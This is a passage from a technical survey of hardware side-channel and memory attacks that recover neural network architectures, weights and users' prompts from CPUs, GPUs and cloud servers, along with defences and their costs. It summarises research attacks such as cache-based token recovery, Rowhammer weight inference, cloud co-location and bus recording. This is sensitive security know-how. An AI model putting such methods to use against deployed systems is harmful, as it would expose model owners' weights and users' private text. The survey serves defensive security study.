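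The spy copied data between two arrays that were too large for the CPU's caches, producing a steady 49 GB per second of memory traffic. When the GPU needed more bandwidth, the copying slowed down. Each measurement took about 0.7 milliseconds. An average convolutional layer in VGG-19 ran for 3.5 milliseconds, long enough for several measurements, but a pooling layer took only 0.29 milliseconds, so the spy would rarely get a separate measurement of it.

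Cieslewicz turned these measurements into a list of layers with software adapted from speech recognition, an approach that DeepSniffer had also used. The thesis reports an average error of 5% in the list of layers, but the separate results vary widely:

| Network | Errors as a share of the number of layers |
|---|---|
| Randomly generated networks | 2.5% |
| VGG-19 | 8.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 | 13.6% |
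| ResNet-18 | 17.0% |

The random networks resembled those in the training set, so the results for the published networks are a better guide to how the attack would perform on an unfamiliar design. The software identified only convolutional and pooling layers and the loading and saving of data. It did not recover the layers' sizes or the connections between them.

The experiment also gave the spy considerable help. The victim's program signalled when it was running, and the spy had two CPU cores to itself, which a phone app could not normally arrange. The software combined 150 recordings of each network. Its error rate rose noticeably with fewer than ten, but using more than about 25 brought little improvement. Encrypting the memory would not prevent this attack, because the spy measures only how busy the memory is.

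### Congestion on PCIe

A server may have more devices than its CPU has PCIe connections, so a switch lets several devices share one. If their combined traffic exceeds the connection's capacity, some of it has to wait. In *Invisible Probe* (2021), Tan, Wan and colleagues used these delays to spy on a GPU. The attacker controls another device behind the same switch, such as a fast network card, and times its transfers. When the victim's GPU sends or receives a lot of data, the attacker's transfers take longer.

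This channel depends on bandwidth and requires the two devices to share a switch. The channel that Song and colleagues found depends mainly on the number of pages. A shared switch could not have caused the delays in their workstation, because its GPUs had separate PCIe connections to the processor.

An attacker who measures PCIe congestion can learn when a model loads and roughly how much data moves between host and GPU. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the memory accesses that would reveal the layers don't cross PCIe. The attacker may still recognise a known program by the timing of its transfers, but learns much less than someone who can record the traffic.

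PCIe can also leak information between tenants in separate MIG partitions, because their data travels over the same link to the host. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found leaks outside the GPU's cores and caches, including from how GPUs divide PCIe bandwidth, changes in the memory's clock speed, and the circuits that process video and JPEG images. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite this work as showing that such channels can bypass MIG without administrator rights.

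### Watching traffic on NVLink

NVLink lets one GPU read another GPU's memory, which can expose the second GPU's cache. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues studied a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight Pascal-generation GPUs. SC Magazine's *Novel Multi-GPU Targeted Side-Channel Attacks Examined* explains that a spy program on one GPU could cause contention in the cache of the victim's GPU. The spy program used this contention to map the victim's memory accesses over time and identify the application.

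*NVBleed* measures traffic on the link instead of activity in the remote cache. In tests on a DGX-1 and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs, a spy could either time its own transfers, which slow down when another program uses the link, or read the NVLink performance counters. Some of these counters add up the traffic from every program on the link, including other users' programs.

Two cooperating programs exchanged about 70,000 bits per second by timing transfers, with an error rate of 4.78%. This was more than 3,000 times as fast as the most reliable channel through host memory. A spy in the same virtual machine as the victim used the counters to identify which of 18 neural network and scientific applications was running, with an F1 score of 97.8%.

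One attack worked between two virtual machines on Google Cloud. Each had its own GPUs, and the NVLink connection between them was not in use. The spy in one machine could not create contention on the link, but it could still read counters that reflected the traffic of the victim in the other. If the current driver blocked access to the counters, the spy could install an older driver in its own virtual machine. It identified which 3D character, out of 50, the victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. The researchers did not test this cross-machine attack on a neural network.

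These results complicate NVIDIA's response to Nazaraliyev and colleagues that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. On Google's V100 machines, the physical link remained even though the tenants were not using it to communicate. But both NVLink studies used old hardware. *NVBleed* leaves the newer NVSwitch design, which connects GPUs through separate switch chips, to future work, so its results do not show that current eight-GPU servers leak in the same way.

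### CPU caches and language models on personal computers

People sometimes run a language model on their own computer to keep their conversations private. But another program on that computer can still share a cache with the model, and may learn much more from the cache than from the total amount of memory traffic.

An early attack, *Cache Telepathy* (2020), estimated the layer sizes of networks that ran on a CPU. Later work targeted the user's text. An attacker who can tell which part of a language model's token table has just entered the cache can narrow down the token. Gao, Hu and colleagues used this method in 2025 to recover text from models running locally. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) applies cache attacks to the last step of inference, when software turns the chosen tokens back into text. That step normally happens on the CPU, so running the model on a GPU does not hide it.

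The GPU's memory accesses can also leak through a cache it shares with the CPU. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SLAC*, using an ordinary program on the CPU of Apple's M1 chip to spy on neural networks running on the GPU.

This spy, like the one in *SPARLEAK*, fills part of a shared cache and checks which of its data the victim has displaced. The M1's shared cache is divided into sets, and each memory address can use only one of them. If the spy's data in a set has been displaced, the GPU has probably used an address belonging to that set.

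Apple's design makes the preparation difficult. Data that the GPU reads goes straight into the shared cache, but data that the CPU reads goes first into the CPU's private caches. The spy has to overfill one of these before its data spills into the shared cache. Apple also does not publish the rule that assigns addresses to cache sets, which combines many bits of each address. Xu and colleagues worked out the rule by having the GPU read one address at a time and checking which of the spy's data was displaced from the shared cache. Addresses that displaced the same data belonged to the same set.

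In attacks on two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, the spy recovered keywords from the user's input with up to 94.8% accuracy and tokens from the model's answers with up to 88.9%. The spy also attacked graph neural networks, which process data about connections, such as who knows whom in a social network, and recovered more than 90% of the connections across five datasets.

A covert channel through the same cache carried 62,500 bits per second. When the spy also used the GPU, which can fill the cache about 6.4 times faster, the speed rose to 400,000 bits per second. These figures are for Apple's M1 chip, introduced in 2020. Other chips may keep the GPU's data out of the shared cache or assign addresses differently, so an attacker would need to study each design.

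### Page faults and locks

CPUs and GPUs can also interfere with each other through the driver that moves pages between their memories. Wang and colleagues showed that the timing of these moves can reveal a neural network's layers.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used similar delays on the GH200 to identify programs that ran only on the CPU. They traced this leak to a lock in the operating system. Before the driver moves a page, it must read the map of a program's memory, and wait if another operation is changing that map. Changes take priority over reads, so a program that often allocates and frees memory can delay the driver, which the spy detects when its own page arrives late.

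Giving each tenant a separate virtual GPU may not prevent such leaks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe an attack, MIGraine (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026), that leaked information between MIG partitions even when the operator had set them up as separate virtual GPUs. The attack uses competition over page faults, the requests a GPU makes when it needs a missing page.

### Inferring weights from memory errors

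In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) recovered some bits of a network's weights by causing errors in the attacker's own memory. None of the timing attacks described so far recovered a network's weights.

The attack uses Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Each memory cell stores a bit as an electrical charge. If a program opens one row of cells very often, charge can leak from the cells in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Most Rowhammer attacks use this to damage someone else's data.

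An earlier attack called RAMBleed had shown that the same effect can reveal a victim's data without the attacker reading or changing the victim's memory. Some weak cells flip reliably only when the cells directly above and below them contain the opposite value. Suppose the attacker owns a weak cell containing 0, and the cells above and below it both contain copies of the same secret bit. The attacker makes the system repeatedly open the two rows holding those copies, then checks the weak cell. If it has changed to 1, the secret bit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0.

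Rakin and colleagues made this efficient enough to collect large numbers of bits from a neural network, but it still could not recover every weight. VGG-11 has about 1,056 million bits at one byte per weight, so an attacker who recovered 90% of them would still be missing more than 100 million.

The attacker estimates the missing bits by training a substitute network. The recovered bits restrict each weight to a range of values. For example, if a weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 and its first two bits are 01, it must be between 64 and 127. Training then pulls the weight towards the middle of that range while adjusting the network to classify images correctly.

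The substitutes for two types of deep network classified more than 90% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Altered images made using the substitutes reduced the original network's accuracy to 1% or 2%. Knowing only the first bit of each weight was enough for a similarly strong attack.

In the attack by Rakin and colleagues, the attacker's program shared the DDR3 or DDR4 memory that held the victim model's weights. The attacker needed to know the model's architecture and have up to 10% of its training data, but did not need to see its outputs. They tested image classifiers that were tiny by current standards, and they did not attack GPU memory.

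Protections against Rowhammer can create a timing signal. When a program uses one bank heavily, newer memory chips perform extra refreshes, which restore the charge in the cells. These refreshes delay other accesses. *Not so Refreshing* used the delays to identify applications on GPUs with GDDR6 memory, with F1 scores of up to 95%. On smaller chips with LPDDR5, a type of memory common in phones, it also identified websites and videos.

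### Can memory errors expose a model on a GPU?

*GPUHammer* used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA GPU to damage a network's weights and reduce its accuracy, but found only about 16 vulnerable bits per gigabyte. An attack like DeepSteal needs far more, since each vulnerable bit can reveal only the data stored next to it.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. Attacks on CPU memory have reached about 550,000, so a shortage of weak cells no longer rules out a version of DeepSteal for GPUs. Lin and colleagues did not try to infer a neighbour's bits or to get a victim's weights placed next to the weak cells, both of which an attacker would have to do.

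An attacker who flips the right bit in one of the GPU's page tables may gain direct access to another tenant's memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) introduced an attack of this kind. It lets an ordinary GPU program read and write any part of the GPU's memory, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. Such a program could copy another tenant's weights or KV cache exactly, without inferring individual bits or training a substitute.

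NVIDIA's main recommendation against Rowhammer is to turn on error correction (ECC). On these GPUs, ECC probably repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. It stopped the earlier GPU attacks, which flipped too few bits for several to fall in one block. Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Three flips can cause the hardware to "correct" the block to the wrong value without reporting an error.

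On the RTX A6000, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting two wrong bits, and a program could use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this delay to gain extra privileges even with error correction turned on. The attempts were easy to notice, because an uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour and made the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

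The tests covered NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs (2020) with GDDR6 memory. Cloud providers rent out some of these GPUs, but the results do not show that the attack works on the HBM in an H100 or B200.

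## How hard is it to get into position and record enough?

Researchers who test these attacks usually control the machine and run the victim's program themselves. A real attacker has to find a machine that holds something worth stealing, get a probe or a program onto it, and capture the useful part of the bus traffic.

### Reaching the hardware

Physical access is easiest with devices that leave their maker's possession. Someone who buys a camera or a car with a model inside can work on it for months and ruin a few units while learning. The electronics may still be hard to probe. Many phones, for example, stack the memory chip directly on top of the processor, which hides the wires between them.

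Servers in rented racks are harder to reach, but how much harder depends on the building. In a colocation facility, companies install their own servers in a data centre that someone else runs. A company can open its own machines there, so one that hosts other people's confidential VMs could attach an interposer without breaking in. Outsiders have to get past the building's security. RAND (2024), a report on protecting AI model weights from theft, describes a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which intruders incapacitated a guard and took server equipment. It also describes attackers who posed as night cleaners and installed keystroke recorders on computers at a bank in London. Installing an interposer takes similar physical access, though neither group touched a memory bus.

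The largest cloud companies guard their buildings much more closely. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of this, fit it to a server and get the results out. They would also have to switch the server off to fit an interposer.

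The attacker must also choose the right server, and a technician may not know which customer's work is running on which machine. This matters less to someone who wants a model's weights, because any copy will do. *CloakLM* points out that training takes place in a few closely managed clusters, while companies copy the finished model to many rented machines and leave it there for long periods. Someone who wants a particular person's prompts must monitor the machine that handles them while it is processing them.

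In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded buildings resist interposer attacks better, but does not cover attackers who get in through poor management or tampered hardware. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) trust cloud companies because a company caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is a good reason to expect honest company policy, but a weaker reason to trust every employee, since an employee who takes a bribe doesn't bear the company's losses.

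Remote customers often cannot tell what kind of building their server is in. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, and anyone can run it on a suitable server at home. That server's Intel TDX attestation looks the same as one from a Google data centre because, at the time of the post, Google did not add its own signature.

### Insiders, suppliers and governments

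RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed much more about physical access and supply chains, and especially about side channels.

RAND's recommended precautions roughly indicate which attacks it expects from which attackers. RAND sets out five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last. The third level, which should stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, introduces regular searches for unauthorised devices. The fourth, which should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, introduces protection against eavesdropping on the machines that store the weights.

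An attacker who tampers with a memory module or cable before delivery doesn't have to get past the data centre's guards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists this among the threats that data centres neglect. But the attacker has little control over which server the part ends up in, and needs a way to operate the part and retrieve the data. Governments have made much larger efforts. RAND cites the CIA and German intelligence, which secretly bought the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG and gained access to dozens of countries' secrets over several decades.

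A government may not need to tamper with anything, because courts can order a cloud provider to hand over stored data and keep quiet about it. The US government can also demand records through national security letters, which forbid the recipient to tell the customer. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The letters cover only certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so the Ritual employee's post overstates their reach when it suggests that someone with such a letter could get nearly everything from a cloud provider's lawyers.

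With a TEE, the provider should have no readable data to hand over. The post's author speculates that a government could get around this by combining the provider's access with secret keys from the chip's manufacturer, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Governments can also use force. According to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres during the 2021 coup in Myanmar and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

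In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI laboratories, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for the most capable attackers, assuming an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want tamper protection around an accelerator's memory, where data is unencrypted during use, and note that today's commercial products exclude physical attacks. They evidently do not think a sealed package is enough against this kind of attacker, although Volos and colleagues considered memory inside one reasonably safe.

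### Landing on the same machine as a chosen victim

A tenant needs no physical access, but their program has to run on the victim's machine. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) gives a formula for the chance of this happening if a cloud places its customers at random:

chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − v/N)^a

Here N is the number of physical machines, v is the number that hold at least one of the victim's virtual machines, and a is the number of virtual machines the attacker starts. If the victim is on one of 1,000 machines, an attacker who starts 100 virtual machines has a 9.5% chance of sharing a machine with the victim, and needs to start 693 for a 50% chance. If the victim is on 20 of the 1,000 machines, starting 100 gives an 87% chance.

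Real clouds don't place customers at random, and an attacker who learns how they assign machines can do much better than chance. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in containers (lightweight isolated environments) and chooses the machines for them. They first needed a way to recognise a machine from inside a container. Processors have a counter that starts at zero when the machine starts up and rises at a steady rate, so dividing its value by that rate gives the time since startup. Few machines started in the same second, so the startup time usually identifies the machine.

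The researchers found that Google kept each customer's containers on a small group of preferred machines, but spread them more widely when demand was high. They used one account as the attacker and two others as victims. Starting 4,800 containers often put none of them on a victim's machine, because the accounts had different preferred machines. Making the attacker's services look busy worked much better, because Google then spread the attacker's containers across more machines.

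| Google data centre | Machines found | Victim containers reached by simple launching (two accounts) | Victim containers reached by the improved method | Cost of the improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 0%, 0% | 98%, nearly 100% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 0%, 81% | 61%, 90% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | $27 |

The results changed little when the victim ran 20 containers or 200. Cloud providers often limit new accounts, for example to 10 containers per service, until the customer has used the service steadily for several months. The dollar figures don't account for this obstacle. The researchers reported their findings to Google in August 2023, and Google may have changed its placement rules since then.

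*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on Microsoft's Azure Functions. The attacker deployed 64 small programs, which reached an average of 230 machines, and shared a machine with the victim in all five attempts. The whole project cost less than $25. In both studies, the researchers owned the victim accounts.

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) say in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that cloud companies still doubt that attackers can find their victims and overcome the noise of a busy machine. To answer that doubt, they leaked information from one customer to another on the public Cloud Run service. They attacked a vulnerable program for signing messages, which is a much smaller task than following a neural network.

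### Who shares a GPU?

Both placement studies covered small programs on ordinary CPUs. Their success rates probably don't apply to GPUs, because providers allocate GPUs differently. No one appears to have published a similar measurement for GPUs.

Large models mostly run on whole servers, such as Amazon's p5.48xlarge, which has eight H100s. When one customer rents all the GPUs in a server, no other customer is on it to time accesses to its caches or host memory. *CloakLM* notes that such customers may still share a rack and network equipment with others.

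Providers also rent out single GPUs from larger servers. Each customer then has their own GPU caches and GPU memory but may share the host's memory controllers with others, as in the setup Song and colleagues tested. Customers can sometimes rent a fraction of a smaller GPU. For example, Microsoft's NVads A10 v5 virtual machines start at one-sixth of an A10. Providers can also rent out MIG partitions of larger GPUs.

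The attacks that revealed the most about users' text require closer sharing. SPARLEAK, which reconstructed most of a model's answers, works only if the spy and the victim share a GPU cache. Time-slicing without partitions allows this, but it seems to be used mainly within one organisation, to divide a GPU among its own staff or programs. The likely spy is then a colleague, a student on a university cluster or compromised software.

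People who use the same chatbot share its GPUs and weights too, but they send text and cannot run a timing program there.

Searching for a victim would also cost more with GPUs. Suppose a provider rents out single GPUs across 1,000 servers and places customers at random. By the 2015 formula, an attacker would need to rent 693 GPUs for an even chance of getting one in a particular server. At an assumed $3 an hour each, these would cost about $2,100 an hour. The provider would also need to have that many free and let a new customer rent them.

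Customers keep sharing machines because it is cheaper. Shao and colleagues estimate that a modest workload costs about $17 a month on Amazon's shared service and $33 on Microsoft's, compared with $323 and $444 for the cheapest machines reserved for one customer.

### How quickly a recorder fills up

An attacker with a probe in place has to store the data as fast as it arrives, or hold it in a fast buffer and stop when the buffer is full. Zhu and colleagues used an 8 GB buffer to record PCIe. An H100 can read its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so a complete recording would fill a buffer of that size in about 2.4 milliseconds. One channel of DDR5 memory running at 38.4 GB per second would fill it in about 0.2 seconds.

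For comparison, the 140 GB in the last column is the size of Llama-3-70B's weights at 16 bits each.

| Connection | Speed | Time to fill 8 GB | Time for 140 GB to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 memory | 3,350 GB/s | 2.4 ms | 42 ms |
| PCIe 5.0 link to one GPU, one direction | about 64 GB/s | 0.13 s | 2.2 s |
| One DDR5 channel | 38.4 GB/s | 0.21 s | 3.6 s |

These are maximum speeds, and real traffic is slower. The 42 milliseconds is also only a reference figure, because the model doesn't fit on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. It would fit on two, and each would read its half in about 21 milliseconds.

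An 8 GB buffer holds less than 6% of the 140 GB model. Any cheap drive can hold the whole model, but a drive that writes 10 GB per second is too slow to record the traffic. It would take four such drives to keep up with the DDR5 channel and 335 for the H100.

Repetition helps the attacker, because a GPU rereads the weights for every new token. A recorder could capture a different part of the model each time, and 18 full buffers would cover all 140 GB. The attacker would have to start each recording at the right point, and the data would have to be unencrypted. For an H100 this remains hypothetical, because no one has publicly shown a way to tap the wires inside the package. The attacker would have fewer chances to record user data, because the GPU rereads the KV cache only until the answer is finished and produces new activations at every step.

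RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a large model's full weights through a side channel, because the weights are so big and side channels are so slow. Measured speeds support this for timing attacks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues' faster covert channel on the GH200 carried 15,500 bits per second. At that rate, sending 140 GB would take more than two years, even with a program already inside that could read the weights, while a 256-bit encryption key would take 17 milliseconds. RAND therefore treats keys as the more realistic target, since a stolen key may unlock the weights. The objection applies much less to a probe on a memory bus, because the bus carries the data at full speed.

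### Recording less than everything

An attacker who wants only the access pattern doesn't need to record the data. Server memory traffic moves in 64-byte blocks, so a DDR5 channel running at 38.4 GB per second carries 600 million blocks per second. If the address, time and direction of each access fit in 8 bytes, the recording is an eighth of the size, and an 8 GB buffer can hold 1.7 seconds of traffic.

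Recordings of neural networks can be compressed far more because the networks read their weights in long, continuous runs. A matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 two-byte weights occupies about 2.1 million consecutive blocks. A recorder that noted only where and when each run started and stopped could describe a read of this matrix in about 32 bytes. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices each, so a summary of one pass through them would take about 18 KB. The recorder would have to recognise the runs in real time, which is difficult if the memory controller scatters the addresses.

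A trigger is a condition that starts a recording, such as an access to a particular address. It helps most when the secret is small. The signing operation that Chuang and colleagues attacked can involve as few as 64 table lookups. If each lookup fetches one 64-byte block, the useful data is 4 KB, about 34 million times smaller than Llama-3-70B.

An observer can also watch just one region of memory. If a language model ran on a CPU, for example, an observer interested in the prompt could record only reads from the table where the model looks up each token. A 1,000-token prompt would produce about 1,000 lookups, or 8 KB of addresses, though caches would hide repeated lookups.

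Some interposer attacks barely involve recording. Battering RAM and DDRop use the interposer to break the machine's memory protection. Ordinary software can then copy the victim's data, and the copying doesn't have to be fast.

Storage doesn't limit tenants who time their own programs. The spy program that Kim and colleagues built takes about 3 milliseconds per measurement, so an hour of results fits in 10 MB. It is limited by how often it can measure and how much other programs disturb it.

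### Traffic spread over many wires

Servers interleave their memory, placing neighbouring blocks on different channels so that all the channels can work at once. A probe on one channel of an eight-channel server captures about an eighth of the traffic, in fragments from all over the model. Someone stealing Llama-3-70B this way would miss more than 120 GB of it.

Interleaving does less to hide the architecture. If the blocks are spread evenly, a 134 MB matrix appears on one channel as about 17 MB, and the observer can multiply by eight to get the full size. An H100 spreads its traffic much further, over 5,120 data wires in five stacks of memory.

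Large models are also divided among GPUs. Serving software often gives each GPU a slice of every matrix so that they can all work on the same layer. An observer of one GPU in eight would count the right number of layers but find every matrix too small, and a thief would need to record all eight. The software can instead give each GPU a few complete layers. An observer of one GPU would then see those layers in full, which may be enough to infer most of the others.

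Batching doesn't protect the weights, because the GPU still reads them once for the whole batch, but it makes users harder to tell apart because their KV caches are mixed together in the same memory. Tenants who spy by timing see only the combined effect of all the requests. The spy that Song and colleagues tested did no better than guessing against a production server handling 48 requests at once.

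A small device has none of these complications. It may have a single memory chip, one processor and one user. The 8 GB buffer could hold 16 copies of a 500 MB VGG-16 model.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using a memory-bus probe or a GPU timing attack to steal a model or private prompts from a working service.

Researchers have come closest to attacking a production system in their work on blockchains, but those demonstrations used test systems. The WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. The TEE.fail team attacked a non-production copy of BuilderNet. Operators evidently took the threat seriously, since the Ritual employee's post reports that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run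 its machines or began to do so.

Some older attacks used such methods in practice. In 2002 Andrew Huang recorded a bus inside Microsoft's Xbox and extracted a secret key that protected the console's startup code. Spies have exploited unintended signals for much longer. *Side Channels*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes equipment built to recover a faint trace of the unencrypted text from an embassy's encrypted traffic. RAND mentions a CIA operation that used microphones in an office below the embassy to pick up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine. In all three cases the attackers wanted a key or a message, which is a tiny amount of data compared with a modern model.

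The known leaks of model weights needed no special equipment. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about Meta and Mistral. In both cases, someone with access to a legitimate copy passed it on. Architecture is even easier to take, since an engineer can remember it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of a company's technical methods.

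The lack of public cases is reasonable evidence that criminals do not use these attacks widely. Thefts for profit tend to surface eventually, when money disappears or a stolen model goes on sale. Criminals also have simpler options, such as stolen passwords and bribes. Cheap interposers that work on current servers have been publicly known only since 2025, so cases have had little time to appear.

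The public record reveals much less about attacks by governments. A passive probe leaves nothing in a server's software logs, and the victim may never think to open the machine. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected attacks will be too low. Outside researchers would also struggle to fill this gap for AI hardware because, as IAPS points out, manufacturers keep the designs secret.

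## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can hide the data on a bus, disguise the pattern of accesses, detect stale or altered memory, or keep attackers away from the machine. Commercial servers use only some of the designs below. Researchers have tested most of the others in simulations or small prototypes, so their costs are less certain.

### Encrypting half of the weights

When the memory chips sit on a circuit board, as in a car computer, the simplest protection is to encrypt everything on the bus. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* reports that this was slow because GDDR buses at the time carried 160 to 484 GB per second, while a typical encryption circuit handled about 8 GB per second. In the paper's simulation of a 2010 NVIDIA GPU with six such circuits, one for each memory controller, encrypting everything slowed three image classifiers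 by 30–38%.

The SEAL design encrypts only half of the weights in most layers. It groups the weights by the input channel they multiply, adds up the absolute values in each group and encrypts the groups with the largest totals, because these usually affect the output most. It also encrypts the matching channels of the activations, since an observer could otherwise use them to calculate the encrypted weights. For example, if a single weight turns an input of 3 into an output of 12, the weight must be 4.

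To choose what proportion of the weights to encrypt, the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the architecture and every unencrypted weight. They filled in the missing weights by training a substitute on the device's answers, starting from 5,000 images of their own. An exact copy would have classified 94% of test images correctly, and a substitute trained without any of the original weights reached 75%. Encrypting 20% of the weights held the substitute to about 80%, and encrypting 40% worked as well as encrypting them all. But the substitute still gave an attacker an advantage in making images that fooled the original until 50% of the weights were encrypted.

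SEAL slowed the simulated GPU by 5–7%, much less than full encryption did. However, the 50% threshold comes from one retraining method and three small networks, and a better method might extract more from the exposed half. SEAL also leaves the addresses readable, so it does not stop an observer from recovering the architecture. Full encryption probably slows GPUs less now than it did in 2020, since NVIDIA now encrypts all traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and its GDDR memory.

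### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. The cost ranged from almost nothing to more than a third of the server's output:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Qwen3.5-9B, unmodified vLLM, eight requests at once | 33% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1.2% in the median test, 6.5% in the worst |
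| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training at 16-bit precision | 11–13% more time per step |
| Eight GPUs, training at 8-bit precision | 24% more time per step |

On a single GPU, most of the delay from confidential mode comes from sending commands. Launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. vLLM submitted about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation, and submitting them in confidential mode added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid much of this delay by recording launches and submitting them together. In the imitation language model with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the software submitted the launches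 separately, but only 4% longer when it combined them all. Combining launches should also leave an operator with fewer events to time.

SGLang lost time for another reason. It normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed most of the slowdown. As of June 2026, serving software did not include this change as standard, so an operator who switches on confidential mode without it may see the larger slowdown.

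With several GPUs, the remaining overhead comes from encrypting NVLink traffic. During prefill, the GPUs exchange activations for the whole prompt and wait for those transfers. They exchange much less at each decode step, so a long answer spreads the initial overhead over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the overhead and kept 94% of the output.

Copying from host to GPU is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 with the mode off. Reading back the 42 GB cache of a very long Llama-3-70B conversation would take 4 to 12 seconds instead of less than one. Services that keep part of the cache in host memory would therefore slow down far more than the table suggests.

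Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published the configurations that performed badly. *CloakLM* cites earlier measurements of about 10–20%, which fall within Asad and Grunseid's range.

### Hiding which address a program wants

The most general way to hide an access pattern is oblivious RAM, which moves data after every use so that the addresses look random. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that arranges memory as a tree.

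For example, a tree with four leaves has one bucket at the root, two in the middle and four at the bottom. Each bucket holds four encrypted blocks, some of them dummies. The processor assigns every block to a random leaf and keeps a private list of the assignments. A block can be in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf.

Suppose the program requests block A, which belongs to leaf 3. The processor reads all three buckets on the path to leaf 3 and finds A among the 12 blocks. It then assigns A to a new random leaf, say leaf 1, re-encrypts the path and writes it back. A stays in a small private store until a later access uses a path that overlaps the one to leaf 1. If the program requests A again, an observer sees a path to another random leaf, just as if the program had requested a different block.

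This small tree moves 24 blocks, 12 in each direction, to deliver one. Llama-3-70B's 140 GB of weights would fill about 2.2 billion blocks of 64 bytes, which would require a larger tree, about 30 levels deep, and about 240 transfers for each useful block. An H100's memory could deliver 140 GB in 42 milliseconds without this protection but would take about 10 seconds with it, and a language model uses its weights for every token.

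Some secrets can be protected by hiding far fewer memory accesses. For example, hiding lookups in the token table could keep them from revealing a prompt. If the table has 128,000 rows of 16 KB, its oblivious-RAM tree would have about 17 levels, and each lookup would move about 2 MB. A model running on a CPU could hide its prompt this way while adding little memory traffic compared with reading its weights.

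The private list also has to stay hidden, and a large list may not fit on the processor. Guo and colleagues put their index in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), assuming that nobody can observe it there, and left the main data in host memory. Their prototype, built on a reconfigurable chip, answered database queries up to 480 times faster than earlier designs, but they did not run a neural network on it.

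Oblivious RAM hides which block a program accesses, but not when or how often the program accesses memory. Banerjee and colleagues identified layers from the amount of traffic alone, so oblivious RAM would need additional padding to stop that attack.

### Disguising the size of each layer

Because most neural networks read their weights in a fixed order, a defence does not need to make that order look random if it can disguise where layers begin and how large they are. Several cheaper schemes do this with dummy data, but *NeuroPlug* describes ways to remove the disguise:

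- One scheme adds dummy writes to a layer's output. The next layer never reads the dummy data, so an observer can discard it.
- Some schemes make layers look larger by adding dummy accesses. An observer who repeats the measurement can find the average amount added, and someone who knows the chip's design may reveal it.
- Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* makes later layers read the dummy data and write it back. The dummy values never change, so with deterministic encryption their ciphertexts never change either, and an observer can recognise them.

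The researchers estimate that breaking these schemes on real chips would take no more than 8 to 10 hours, though they worked with simulations.

NeuroPlug itself compresses the data before encrypting it. The accelerator packs the compressed data into bins of equal size, leaves a random amount of space empty and takes the same time to process each bin. What an observer sees can be written as:

observed size = C·X + N

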